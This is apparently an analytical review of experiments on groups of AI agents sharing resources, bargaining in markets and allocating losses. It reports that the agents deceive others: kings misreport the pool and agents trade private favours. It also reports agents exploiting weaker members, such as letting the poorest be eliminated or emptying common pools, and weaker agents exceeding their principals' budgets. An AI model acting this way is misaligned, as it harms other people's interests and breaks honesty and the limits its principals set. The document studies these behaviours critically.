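- Four equals choose at the same time, and each can take up to 30.
- Three workers choose first. A boss sees what each of them took and then takes up to 30.
- Three peasants choose first, with a limit of 30 each. A king sees what they took and can then take everything that remains.
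- The king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and the announcement can be false.

The boss differs from the equals in when it moves and what it can observe. The first king is also exempt from the cap, and the second also controls what the others know.

The pool starts at 120. If R is what remains after all four agents have taken their amounts, next month's pool is

min(120, 2R),

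so the remainder doubles up to a maximum of 120. If R is below 12, the pool collapses and the game ends. An agent that takes z earns

z/3 + R/4

for that month. If all four agents take 15, then 60 remain and the pool regrows to 120. Each agent earns 5 from its own extraction and 15 from the remainder, for a total of 20. Twelve such months would earn each agent 240.

Now suppose the three peasants take 15 each and the king takes the remaining 75. The king earns 25, each peasant earns 5, and the game ends after the first month. The king has gained an extra 5 but given up the 220 it could have earned over the next eleven months. So even a completely selfish king should hold back for most of the game.

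Nothing regrows after the last month. Each 3 taken then earns the taker 1 and reduces its share of the remainder by only 0.75, so a selfish king does best by taking everything. Agents with equal power have the same incentive, but if each takes 30, the pool is empty and they earn 10 each instead of 20. Groups of Llama, Grok and Gemini agents seem to have done this, because their reported total of 920 equals eleven months at 80 plus a last month at 40. They still count as survivors because the study defines survival as reaching the twelfth month.

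A group can also earn more than 240 per agent. If nobody takes anything, each agent earns 30 a month. Groups of GPT-4o agents with equal power often took less than the pool could sustain and earned about 263 per agent. Taking less lowered their score on Borah's efficiency measure, so total payoff is a better guide to how well a group did.

### Survival by model

The table shows how many runs out of five reached the twelfth month. The number in brackets is the leader's extraction rate, the average share that the boss or king took of what the others had left.

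| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King that can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 (12%) | 5 (30%) | 3 (48%) |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 (37%) | 0 (38%) | 0 (59%) |
| o3 | 5 | 2 (18%) | 2 (42%) | 1 (21%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 (36%) | 0 (40%) | 0 (87%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 (49%) | 0 (96%) | 0 (96%) |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 (36%) | 0 (90%) | 0 (80%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 5 (36%) | 3 (26%) | 3 (30%) |
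| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 (35%) | 5 (15%) | 0 (52%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 (35%) | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 (22%) | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 (42%) | 0 (48%) | 0 (100%) |

For the first six models, on which Borah ran the most detailed tests, the survival rate fell by an average of 53 per cent with a boss, 77 per cent with a king and 87 per cent with a king that could misreport. For all eleven, the falls were 35, 73 and 87 per cent. The effect of an uncapped king is much more consistent than that of a boss, which depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Among the last five models, only Grok had groups that did worse with a boss.

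Five runs per game are few, and they are probably not independent. Borah ran the models at temperature 0, which makes them choose their most likely output each time. In several games, such as those with a Gemma king, all five runs ended with the same figures. The number of models is therefore a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of runs. Borah also tested three higher temperatures. Groups of equals always survived, while groups with a king survived in 13 of 15 runs with GPT-4o and in none with GPT-4o mini.

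### How far the leader decides the outcome

Across the eleven models, the correlation between the leader's extraction rate and the pool's survival time is −0.86. Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, because a leader that takes everything in the first month has both an extraction rate of 100 per cent and the shortest possible survival time.

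The average rate can also make the king look much more moderate than it was. In Llama groups, the peasants took 45 in the first month and the king took 60 of the remaining 75, or 80 per cent. The 15 left over regrew to 30. The peasants then took 27, the king took none of the last 3, and the pool collapsed. The king's average rate over the two months was 40 per cent, the mean of 80 and 0.

In other groups, the peasants took much of the resource before the king moved. Peasants running o4-mini took about 27 each in the first month, leaving the king only about 39 of the 120. One of them used backward induction, reasoning from the last month back to the first, to argue that everyone would take the maximum every month. Peasants running o3 similarly argued that the king would take whatever they left.

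This argument holds for the last month but not for the month before. Suppose the peasants leave 60 in month 11. If the king takes it all, it earns 20 and the game ends. If it takes nothing, it earns 15 and the pool regrows to 120. Even if the peasants then take 30 each, the king can take the last 30 and earn another 10, for a total of 25. A selfish king that plans one month ahead would leave the pool alone if the peasants have left enough in it. The peasants' pessimism, which Borah describes as rational, is rational only if the game lasts a single round or the king cannot plan.

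Some kings did fail to plan. A GPT-4o mini king compared its earnings for the current month at several levels of extraction and took 72 of the 78 remaining units, which left too little to regrow. Yet GPT-4o mini answered correctly every time when asked separately for a sustainable amount, and all six models tested scored at least 92 per cent on a question about earnings over several rounds. The prompts may have encouraged short-term thinking, because they include a formula for "your payoff this month" but no instruction to maximise total earnings.

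### Equal payoffs and unequal power

Borah measures payoff equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, so a value of 1 means all four agents earned the same. Groups of equals scored between 0.98 and 1. Averaged over all models, equality fell by 4 per cent with a boss, 15 per cent with a king and 29 per cent with a king that could misreport. Grok with a misreporting king scored 0.25, the lowest value possible for four agents. The king took all 120 in the first month, and the peasants earned nothing.

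Groups can score high on equality even when control isn't widely shared. GPT-5 groups with a king scored 0.95, but they earned only about 46 per agent because the pool soon collapsed. GPT-5 groups with a boss scored 0.94, although the boss took about 30 in most months and each worker took about 9. If this continues for eleven months and everyone takes the maximum in the last month, the boss earns about 293 and each worker about 216, which reproduces the reported total and equality score almost exactly. The boss took more than half of what was extracted in a normal month, but all four agents also earned a share of what remained, so their total earnings look fairly equal.

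Moving last can therefore be an advantage even with a cap, because workers who expect the boss to take the maximum may take less themselves. One o3 worker reasoned that the boss would probably take 30 and that the workers should limit themselves to about 10 each to keep the pool full.

### The same king rule with different models

GPT-4o and GPT-5 groups both survived every run among equals and every run with a boss. With a king, GPT-4o groups survived all five runs, while GPT-5 groups survived none and lasted 3.8 months on average. Both had the same rules and starting pool, so the king rule alone cannot explain the difference.

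GPT-4o peasants took 12 each in the first month, and the king took 17 on average. This total of about 53 was low enough for the pool to regrow fully. One king took nothing that month and said it wanted to signal its commitment to sustainability. But in the last month, GPT-4o kings took about 75, and their stated reasons changed from preserving the pool to maximising that month's payoff.

GPT-5 peasants took nearly 16 each in the first month and the king took about 26, for a total of about 73. This was too much for the pool to recover fully, and heavy extraction continued in the following months. The king took slightly less in the first month than GPT-5 bosses usually did, and the leader's average extraction rate was almost the same in the two games, at 37.5 and 37.3 per cent. The clearest early difference was among the other three agents, which took much less under a boss. Some GPT-5 peasants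 explained that taking the maximum would guarantee them something if the king emptied the pool. The king's right to take everything therefore seems to have led peasants to take more even before the king used it, because they no longer expected to benefit from restraint.

Gemini groups survived under the same rule in another way. The king could take most of the pool but left it to the peasants, taking more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in only one month out of twelve. The peasants took more than an equal share every month.

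Equal rules were safe with ten of the eleven models, but the king rule was safe with only two. This suggests that the structure determines how much the outcome depends on the agents' dispositions, especially those of the most powerful agent. It also means that good behaviour among equals is a poor test for a model that will later have special rights, because GPT-5 would have passed that test as easily as GPT-4o.

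"Disposition" covers several things, including greed, planning and expectations about others. Borah tried to separate motives by having two people label 360 samples of the agents' reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. They labelled GPT-5 leaders' reasoning as prosocial in 80 per cent of samples when the leaders were bosses, 25 per cent when they were kings, and none when they were kings that could misreport. The labels deserve some caution, because the paper reports figures such as 88 and 78 per cent for categories with only ten samples each. The paper also claims that subordinates were consistently more prosocial than leaders, but its figures show the reverse for GPT-4o and o3 with an ordinary king.

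All four agents in a group also ran on the same model, so the GPT-5 result could be due to the king, the peasants or the combination. Testing a GPT-4o king with GPT-5 peasants, and then a GPT-5 king with GPT-4o peasants, would show which role matters more. These mixed groups would also be closer to a deployment in which the agents have different owners.

### Role names and the human comparison

Words such as "king" and "peasant" could lead a model to act out a familiar story. Borah repeated the king game with neutral names such as "Agent D" and found almost no change. GPT-4o groups still survived every run, with the leader taking 30 per cent of what remained, and GPT-4o mini groups still collapsed every time, with the leader taking 98 per cent. This is good evidence for those two models, but their behaviour was already the most extreme. GPT-5 would have been more informative, since its groups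 changed the most between the boss and king prompts. The ordinary king prompt also mentions a "sovereign right" to the remaining pool, which the boss prompt does not.

Borah also reports that GPT-4o kings came closest to human ones, taking $17.40 in the first month compared with $18.16 for people. But $18.16 is only the amount that human kings took beyond the first $30. Cox and colleagues plotted 30 minus the king's extraction, so the human total was about $48. On that figure, Llama's 60 is closest, and GPT-4o kings were far more restrained than people. However, the students played a single round, so the last month would be a fairer comparison than the first.

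### What the cap achieves

The cap is the only remedy Borah tests, by comparing the boss with the king. For the six main models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 months with a boss and 4.5 with a king. It lasted longer with the boss in 22 of 30 pairs of runs, equally long in seven and shorter in one. GPT-5 agents earned about 235 each with a boss and 46 with a king. Even GPT-4o agents, whose groups survived both games, earned more with a boss (271 versus 238).

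This is fairly strong evidence that capping the most powerful agent helps, since the cap works without changing the model. Borah likens the cap to the graduated sanctions Ostrom considered important for communities that share a resource. The comparison is loose, because a sanction punishes a violation after it happens, while the cap makes the violation impossible.

The cap was also weak. Four agents that take 30 each still empty the pool in the first month, and GPT-4o mini groups with a boss never survived. An enforced limit of 15 for all four agents would have made collapse impossible, even if the agents were not disposed to cooperate, because at least 60 would remain every month. Such a limit is harder to set outside a simulation, because the designer has to know how fast the resource regrows, and agents with different needs may have good reasons to want more than an equal share.

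### A king that controls information

Among the six main models, kings that could misreport the pool did so in 108 of 115 months. Most announced too little, which could persuade peasants to take less and leave more for the king. In one run, a GPT-4o king announced 100 instead of 120. The peasants took 9 each, and the king took 60 of the remaining 93.

These figures are weak evidence of how often models would deceive without being invited to, because the prompt told the king that its announcement "does not need to match the true pool value". The prompt also warned the peasants that the announcement might be false and told them that the pool was worth $120, so an o3 peasant could recognise a false announcement in the first month.

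For the six main models, giving the king the right to misreport did not significantly shorten the life of the pool compared with an ordinary king, but it made payoffs less equal and increased the king's share. Control of information therefore seems to have mainly redistributed the resource. Gemini, which was not part of this analysis, was an exception, as its groups went from five survivals to none.

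A false announcement can also protect the pool. One o3 king announced 80 instead of 120 and then took nothing itself, arguing that the resource was worth more if it could regrow. On average, o3 groups lasted slightly longer with a misreporting king than with an ordinary one, though five runs are too few to show that the announcements caused the difference.

Recognising a lie gave the peasants little protection. In a separate test, o4-mini identified every false announcement, but its groups still collapsed after about one month. The peasants could not correct the announcement for one another or restrain the king. Giving them an independent reading of the pool would end the king's control over information, but the king would still have the right to take everything.

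SovSim also gives the agents no way to agree on a limit, form a coalition or punish anyone. Communication was important in GovSim, so its absence may make SovSim's kings look more destructive than they would be in a group that can talk. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes another approach from GovSim, which is to tell agents that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. This might have helped the Llama peasants, which took too much from a pool that had already shrunk. It would probably do less for peasants that understood the limit but expected the king to ignore it.

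## Stronger and weaker agents in one market

The king in the resource game had power because the rules gave it special rights. In a market where all agents have the same rights, people can still do worse than others because their agents are less capable.

### Project Deal

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees traded their own belongings through AI agents. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each agent then got $100 and spent a week in December 2025 posting offers, haggling and closing deals on the office chat platform without consulting anyone.

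Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. The employees later exchanged their goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
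|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. The price estimates compare sales of the same item in different runs. The average price was about $20, and Opus gained sellers roughly 13 per cent of that per item and saved buyers roughly 12 per cent. Participants sold about 2.8 items and bought about 2.8 per run, so better prices alone would put an Opus user about $14.50 ahead of a Haiku user.

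Some price gaps were much larger than the average, which was $3.64 for the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked $60 and competing bidders pushed the price to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities to trade.

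Two extra deals per person is a lot when the average was 5.7, but some of them may be deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. The real run had 186 deals and the other three averaged 199, so trade doesn't seem to have fallen when half the agents were weaker. The results show the gap between people in a mixed market, not how much everyone would gain from a better model. If every agent improved equally, whatever sellers gained from higher prices, buyers would still lose.

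### What the participants noticed

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 survey participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. They rated individual deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 meant fair to both sides.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices. Even if 61 per cent of all users preferred their Opus result, as in this sample, a test with 28 people would detect that preference only about one time in six. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If those parties were the seller and the buyer, Opus's advantages in the two roles would largely cancel out in the average. On the other hand, participants could compare their results from all four runs. A disadvantage would be harder to spot in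 an ordinary market, where they would see only one result.

Tougher instructions may not help either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had stated higher asking prices in their interviews. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. However, participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between randomly assigned models.

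### Bargaining skill in other experiments

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar gap in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and weak sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less, than when both sides used DeepSeek-R1. The sellers' figures are for price, although the paper describes them as lost profit, so profits must have fallen by a larger percentage. The average sale was about $1.4 million, so these percentages probably reflect real estate more than electronics.

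Weaker agents also broke their principals' limits more often. Qwen2.5 7B agreed to pay more than the buyer's budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. A large budget could also be a disadvantage, because several models didn't bargain as hard when they had more to spend. Some revealed their budget and then paid more than the retail price.

A more capable model does not always get more for its principal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, GPT-5.2 buyers made more balanced deals that left more of the gains to the seller. Such deals may be good for the market as a whole, but a buyer who pays for a better agent might not expect them. The outcome depends on both an agent's bargaining skill and how hard it tends to push for its principal.

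### Speed and writing style

An agent can also have an advantage before any bargaining begins. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for the cheapest restaurant or contractor that met all of the customer's requirements. These agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and almost never accepted the third.

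Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where the model chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. They conclude that agents ignore better offers that arrive late, but this conclusion depends on how the offers differed. In a related test of list order, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical in the test of response order, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer.

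There is some indirect evidence that haste harms customers. When agents could choose from 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers. A market could reduce the reward for speed by collecting offers for a fixed time and showing them together. This might work well, because the strongest models showed little preference for any position in a list of search results.

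Agents may also favour sellers who use a language model to write their descriptions. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. The table shows how often humans and models chose the item with GPT-4's description.

| Type of item | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
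| Films | 58% | 70% |

The human figures come from only six research assistants per type of item, but the gap for products is probably too large to be due to the small sample. For films described by GPT-3.5, there was almost no gap. Laurito and colleagues worry about a "gate tax", where people must pay for a good model to write for them or risk other people's agents passing them over.

The tax would be more likely to concentrate control if each model favoured its own writing, because sellers would then need the model that most buyers use. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data and found no clear sign of such a preference. Models chose their own text about 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with an uncertainty interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design would probably have detected a 5-point preference but could have missed a 3-point one. On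 this evidence, sellers need access to a good model, but it doesn't matter much which company made it.

### From better terms to control

An agent with a bargaining advantage gets better terms in deals that the other side can refuse, while whoever controls a market can determine what others get even if they refuse. The Opus agents had only a bargaining advantage, since no participant's agent had to trade with them. A market's operator has some control from the start because it writes the rules, but a trader would have to acquire control over time.

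For that to happen, the same people would have to keep the better agents, which is plausible if better models cost more. Project Deal shows that an advantage can persist over many deals, but not who would have it in an ordinary market, because it assigned the models at random and lasted only a week.

The winners would also have to turn their gains into further advantages. A shopper who saves 2 per cent on groceries and spends the savings elsewhere gets a modest benefit each time. A merchant who reinvests everything and gains an extra 2 per cent on each deal has twice the capital of an otherwise equal rival after 35 deals. None of these experiments tested reinvestment. The markets in *Magentic Marketplace* were static, and Anthropic leaves open whether inequality would compound. Laurito and colleagues argue that disadvantages accumulate, but they rely on research into how people discriminate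 against each other.

Next, the others would have to lose their alternatives, for instance if rival businesses closed. The preference for first offers could let one fast seller take most of the trade, but no business in the simulation could grow or go bankrupt. The music experiments showed that small early leads can grow, but those leads were in popularity rather than wealth.

Finally, the leading trader would have to use its position to dictate terms, alone or by colluding with others on prices. The experiments with kings show how agents may use such power once they have it, but not that a skilled trader could acquire it. There is good evidence for the initial advantage but very little for the later steps.

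### Equal budgets in a designed market

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, argues that people should design agent markets deliberately before large inequalities develop. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where agents trade with each other. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without intervention, a large and highly permeable one will emerge by accident, and a crash among agents could then spread to the human economy. A separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, would give the human economy some protection.

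The same currency could help allocate resources fairly. Every user would get an equal amount, and the agents would bid in auctions for shared resources such as computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. An allocation passes his "envy test" if no one would prefer another person's purchases and unspent money to their own.

Suppose Ana and Ben start with 100 credits each. Ana's agent buys a night of fast computing for 60, and Ben's buys a dataset for 50. Ana now has the computing time and 40 credits, and Ben has the dataset and 50 credits. The result passes the test if neither would rather have what the other has.

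Equal budgets would prevent Ana from outbidding Ben just because she is richer. Resetting everyone's budget each month would also stop her from using last month's gains to outbid him, which would interrupt the cycle of reinvestment. Both protections fail if she can freely buy credits with ordinary money.

Equal budgets would not make the agents equally skilled. In Project Deal, where agents bargained instead of bidding in an auction, all of them had the same $100, and Opus still got better prices. An auction can make skill less important. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy for a single item is to bid what the item is worth to the bidder. Skill matters again when an agent has to divide one budget among many auctions.

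A better agent may also get more out of the same resources. If Ana and Ben each buy ten hours of computing, and her agent completes three tasks an hour while his completes one, she gets 30 tasks done and he gets 10. The allocation still passes the envy test, because their purchases are identical. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that stronger agents may bid better and use resources more efficiently, and that people without agents would need some other protection. Their suggestion that equal budgets would offset access to more capable systems therefore seems too optimistic.

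The test also depends on who applies it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the agents could judge the result for their users, but a weak agent that bids badly may also misjudge the result. Asking the users instead might not help, since participants in Project Deal showed no clear sign of noticing which agent had served them worse.

Giving everyone the same strong model would address the difference in skill more directly. In the all-Opus runs, nobody could lose money to someone with a better model. But the whole market would then depend on one company.

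## Rules on who bears the loss when a group fails

Agents that depend on each other can fail together, and then somebody has to bear the loss. If three assistants share a computing budget and overspend it, the operator might shut down all three, the one with the smallest account, or one that the assistants choose by vote. Agents that know the rule may behave differently before anything goes wrong.

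Institutional red-teaming measures such effects by looking for weaknesses in a rule, whereas red-teaming usually means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before deployment. The tester changes only the rule and keeps the agents, their goals and the task the same, so any difference in behaviour should come from the rule. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, explains that language models suit this approach because they can read new rules. Researchers had to build earlier agents for one particular set of rules, so it was hard to define what the same agent would be under another.

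Testing under one set of rules can also hide a problem. In the games in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), five of six models began trading private favours when the manager's role came with pay.

### Three agents and a common fund

Researchers introduced institutional red-teaming in July 2026 and applied it to losses in a benchmark called IABench-CA. Three agents start with 12 units of wealth between them, usually in unequal shares, and must together pay a set amount into a common fund within three rounds. In each round, every remaining agent decides how much to pay, and the group succeeds as soon as the fund reaches the set amount. If the fund is still short after the last round, the game eliminates everyone who is left. The agents cannot communicate, and they are prompted to survive and become the richest.

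The five rules differ in what happens when the fund is short after the first or second round. An eliminated agent loses its remaining wealth and takes no further part.

| Rule | Who goes after a failed round | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Nobody until the end | Each agent waits for the others to pay |
| Random | One agent, drawn by lot | Agents see no link between paying and their own safety |
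| Vote | One agent, chosen by the survivors | Agents save their wealth for a political fight |
| Regressive | The poorest | Richer agents withhold and let the poorest go |
| Progressive | The richest | Agents pay just enough not to be the richest |

"Poorest" and "richest" refer to what the agents have left, so paying into the fund can change who is at risk.

In the researchers' example, agent A has 1 unit, B has 5, C has 6 and the threshold is 10. All three survive if they pay 1, 4 and 5 in the first round. B and C have 11 units between them, so they could also reach the threshold without A. If B and C pay nothing in the first round under the regressive rule, A cannot save itself. Even if it pays its only unit, the fund is 9 short and A is still the poorest. In the second round, once A is gone, B and C can pay the missing amount.

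B and C gain no wealth from this, because together they have to contribute at least 9 units either way. Withholding is stable because neither can safely be the only one to contribute. If B contributes all 5 of its units and the others contribute nothing, the fund is only half full, and B, now the poorest, is eliminated instead of A.

Suppose again that nobody pays in the first round, but under one of the other rules. Removing B leaves the group with 7 units and removing C leaves it with 6, both short of the 10 it needs, so either loss dooms the other two. A random draw dooms the whole group two times out of three. The progressive rule gives C a strong reason to pay, but C cannot reach 10 alone. If the survivors vote, A is the only member the group can lose and still reach 10, so a majority that understands the numbers has a reason to pick the poorest member even though wealth is not part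 of the rule.

### How much the rule mattered

The researchers tried all 19 ways of dividing 12 whole units among three agents, with every threshold from 1 to 12. Seven populations, each running on a single model, played 33,924 games across the resulting 228 contexts. Within every population, changing only the rule moved the mean share of eliminated agents by 22 to 58 percentage points.

| Rule | Mean share of agents eliminated |
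|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0% in five populations, 23% for GPT-5.1, 41% for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Random | 9% to 40% |
| Vote | 8% (GPT-4.1 nano) to 76% (GPT-5.1) |
| Regressive | 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, up to 71% (GPT-5.1) |
| Progressive | 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 22% to 58% for the Claude and GPT-4.1 models |

The researchers conclude that there is no safe default. No rule was safe for all seven populations, but all-or-nothing was an excellent default for five. The other two, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, are the only ones that are not small, cheap models. More capable models may be more inclined to wait for others to contribute, though two cases are too few to show it.

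All-or-nothing also gives the group three rounds to reach the threshold, while the other rules penalise a shortfall after the first round. Both ends of the range from 22 to 58 points seem to come from populations that lost nobody under all-or-nothing and did worst under the progressive rule, so some of the difference may be due to the later deadline rather than to who bears the loss. The other four rules share the same deadline, and the differences between them are still large. Gemini 3 Pro lost 9 per cent of its agents under the progressive rule and 48 per cent under the regressive one. GPT-5.1 lost at least 36 points more under voting than under random draws.

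The regressive rule was never decisively the safest in any context for any population, but in five populations no rule could have beaten all-or-nothing, which eliminated nobody. A more informative result is that the regressive rule eliminated a least-resourced agent in 30 to 87 per cent of games, depending on the population.

Part of the reason seems to be that a rich agent that paid too much could end up at the bottom. When thresholds were high, the richest GPT-4.1 mini agents paid 52 per cent of their wealth and the poorest paid 81 per cent. In the first round, the rule eliminated 265 of the poorest agents, 87 in the middle and 7 of the richest. Some agents openly planned the exploitation, but not always competently. In a game with starting amounts of 0, 2 and 10 and a threshold of 12, one agent planned to let the poorest be eliminated and later pay 12 units as the sole survivor, although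 no agent in that game had more than 10.

For four populations, however, the progressive rule eliminated the most agents. With GPT-4.1 mini, 55 per cent of the first-round reasoning in failed games was about not ending up the richest, and the fund often fell just short. The eliminated agent took an average of 3.7 units out of the game, and the survivors could then cover the shortfall in only 33 per cent of cases, compared with 96 per cent under the regressive rule. Putting the risk on the richest agent protects the others only if that agent can cover the gap and does so.

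Other experiments found agents much less sensitive to the structure of a game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and ten rounds to contribute a total of 120. If the group fell short, the agents risked losing whatever they had kept, with a probability that varied between games. Four of five models paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, and four of five paid even when there was no risk. The level of risk may have mattered so little because equal starting wealth makes an equal split an obvious choice. With unequal wealth, agents have to work out who should pay more.

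Anthropic compared how groups of agents with flat, hierarchical, hub-and-spoke and random structures traded off ethics against business goals. Structure affected the results only through the share of agents with red-teamed prompts, while the choice of model made a large difference. These tests varied how the agents were organised rather than who would bear a loss, so they don't contradict the benchmark, but they suggest that some structural changes have little effect.

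### Whether a vote protects the weakest

A vote gives the poorest agent the same formal say as the richest, and two poorer agents can outvote a rich one. Among GPT-5.1 agents, voting did not protect the poor. First-round payments fell to 5 per cent of the threshold, and agents paid nothing 80 per cent of the time. One agent planned to keep its wealth and argue that the richest should bear most of the burden, although the game gave agents no way to argue.

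The first-round votes removed slightly more of the richest agents (224) than of the poorest (175). But every removal took money from the group, and 87 per cent of failing games ended in a cascade of further losses. GPT-4.1 nano lost only 8 per cent of its agents under the same procedure. Equal votes therefore protect the weakest agents only if the voters also keep the group solvent.

Votes can also follow group membership. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), mixed groups of models voted repeatedly on which member to exclude. When agents saw labels showing each other's model family, they split into voting blocs along those labels, even if the researchers had shuffled them. The match between blocs and labels was between 0.55 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect, compared with at most 0.08 without labels. This score measures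 agreement, so it doesn't show whether blocs mainly removed outsiders. Labels also made groups of 12 about 39 per cent less likely to complete the game.

Hiding players' names may not stop AI models from favouring others from their own provider. Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, ran 999 elimination games in which players had anonymised names and eliminated players chose the winner. These voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider. The preference was strongest for OpenAI finalists, at 15.7 points, and too small to detect reliably for Anthropic finalists.

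In another experiment, voters mostly refused to remove anyone, and this didn't save the group either. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a simulated fishery and wrote their own laws as computer code. In the harshest version, the lake eventually could not feed all five. The agents passed only 3.4 per cent of the proposed laws to exile members, and just 2.5 per cent of communities reached the end without anyone starving.

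When the community began with a reserve of 100 units, that figure rose to 27.5 per cent. The agents passed laws that redistributed the reserve, so proposals to exile members almost disappeared, and ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five agents. IABench-CA doesn't allow transfers, so the group can only decide which members to remove. A fund that reduces the loss might protect weak members better than any rule for allocating the loss.

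A fair procedure may also help. In a test with a fixed exile law, Rehm told voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The law met none of these requirements. Approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points when Rehm told voters that the removed agent would not survive.

### Naming the one at risk

The benchmark's researchers tested GPT-5.1 in 17 contexts to find out why the regressive rule did so much harm. In single-round games, an agent with the fewest resources was eliminated in 81 per cent of cases when the prompt included a statement that the poorest would bear the loss. When the researchers deleted that statement but kept the mechanics and payoffs, the figure fell to 22 per cent, and average contributions rose from 29 to 129 per cent of the threshold.

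They conclude that naming the victim, rather than the payoffs, drives the targeting. But the deleted statement also told agents that the poorest would be removed. A rich agent that knows this can keep its money at little risk, while one that doesn't has to consider that it might be removed itself. The test therefore shows that GPT-5.1 agents exploit knowledge of who is exposed, which doesn't require special sensitivity to names. Neutral wording with the same information made little difference. In three-round games, a least-resourced agent was removed 84 per cent of the time with neutral wording and 87 per cent with the original.

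Anonymity probably also shifted some of the loss from the poorest agents to others. Eliminations of the poorest fell by 0.59 per game, but total eliminations fell by only about 0.39, so eliminations of other agents must have risen by about 0.2. Some agents may have paid so much that they became the poorest. The estimates are uncertain enough that the true shift could be close to zero.

Over three rounds, deleting the statement lowered the figure only from 87 to 65 per cent. The researchers give two reasons. Agents lose less by waiting when more rounds remain, and they can infer the hidden rule from the first elimination, an inference that appears in 65 per cent of the reasoning traces after an elimination. However, most of the targeted eliminations happened in the first round, before there was anything to infer from. The longer game therefore probably weakened the protection more than the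 agents' inferences did.

Under the progressive rule, anonymity raised the share of agents eliminated by 29 percentage points in the three-round games, because the richest agent no longer knew that it was most at risk from a shortfall.

In Rehm's experiment, naming a victim had the opposite effect. Voters approved an exile law 8 per cent of the time when the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed nobody leaving. Most of this gap came from timing, since an immediate removal without a name got only 15 per cent approval. The contrast with GPT-5.1 is plausible because its agents could let the poorest go by doing nothing, while Rehm's had to vote for a removal.

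Naming the victim also protected voters more than other agents. When the removal was due later, approval fell by 38.6 percentage points if the named victim was the voter and by 5.5 if it was another agent. A weak member would have little protection if it relied on the others' reluctance to harm it.

The agents' instructions also affect the outcome. When the benchmark's researchers replaced the competitive goal with a cooperative one, a least-resourced GPT-5.1 agent was still eliminated in 68 per cent of three-round games. Manoranjan and S. (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, found a larger effect from assigned roles, which changed the rate at which groups reached a given equilibrium by up to 90 percentage points, even though the agents knew all the payoffs. A test of a rule should therefore use the same prompts as the deployed agents.

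### The alignment gap

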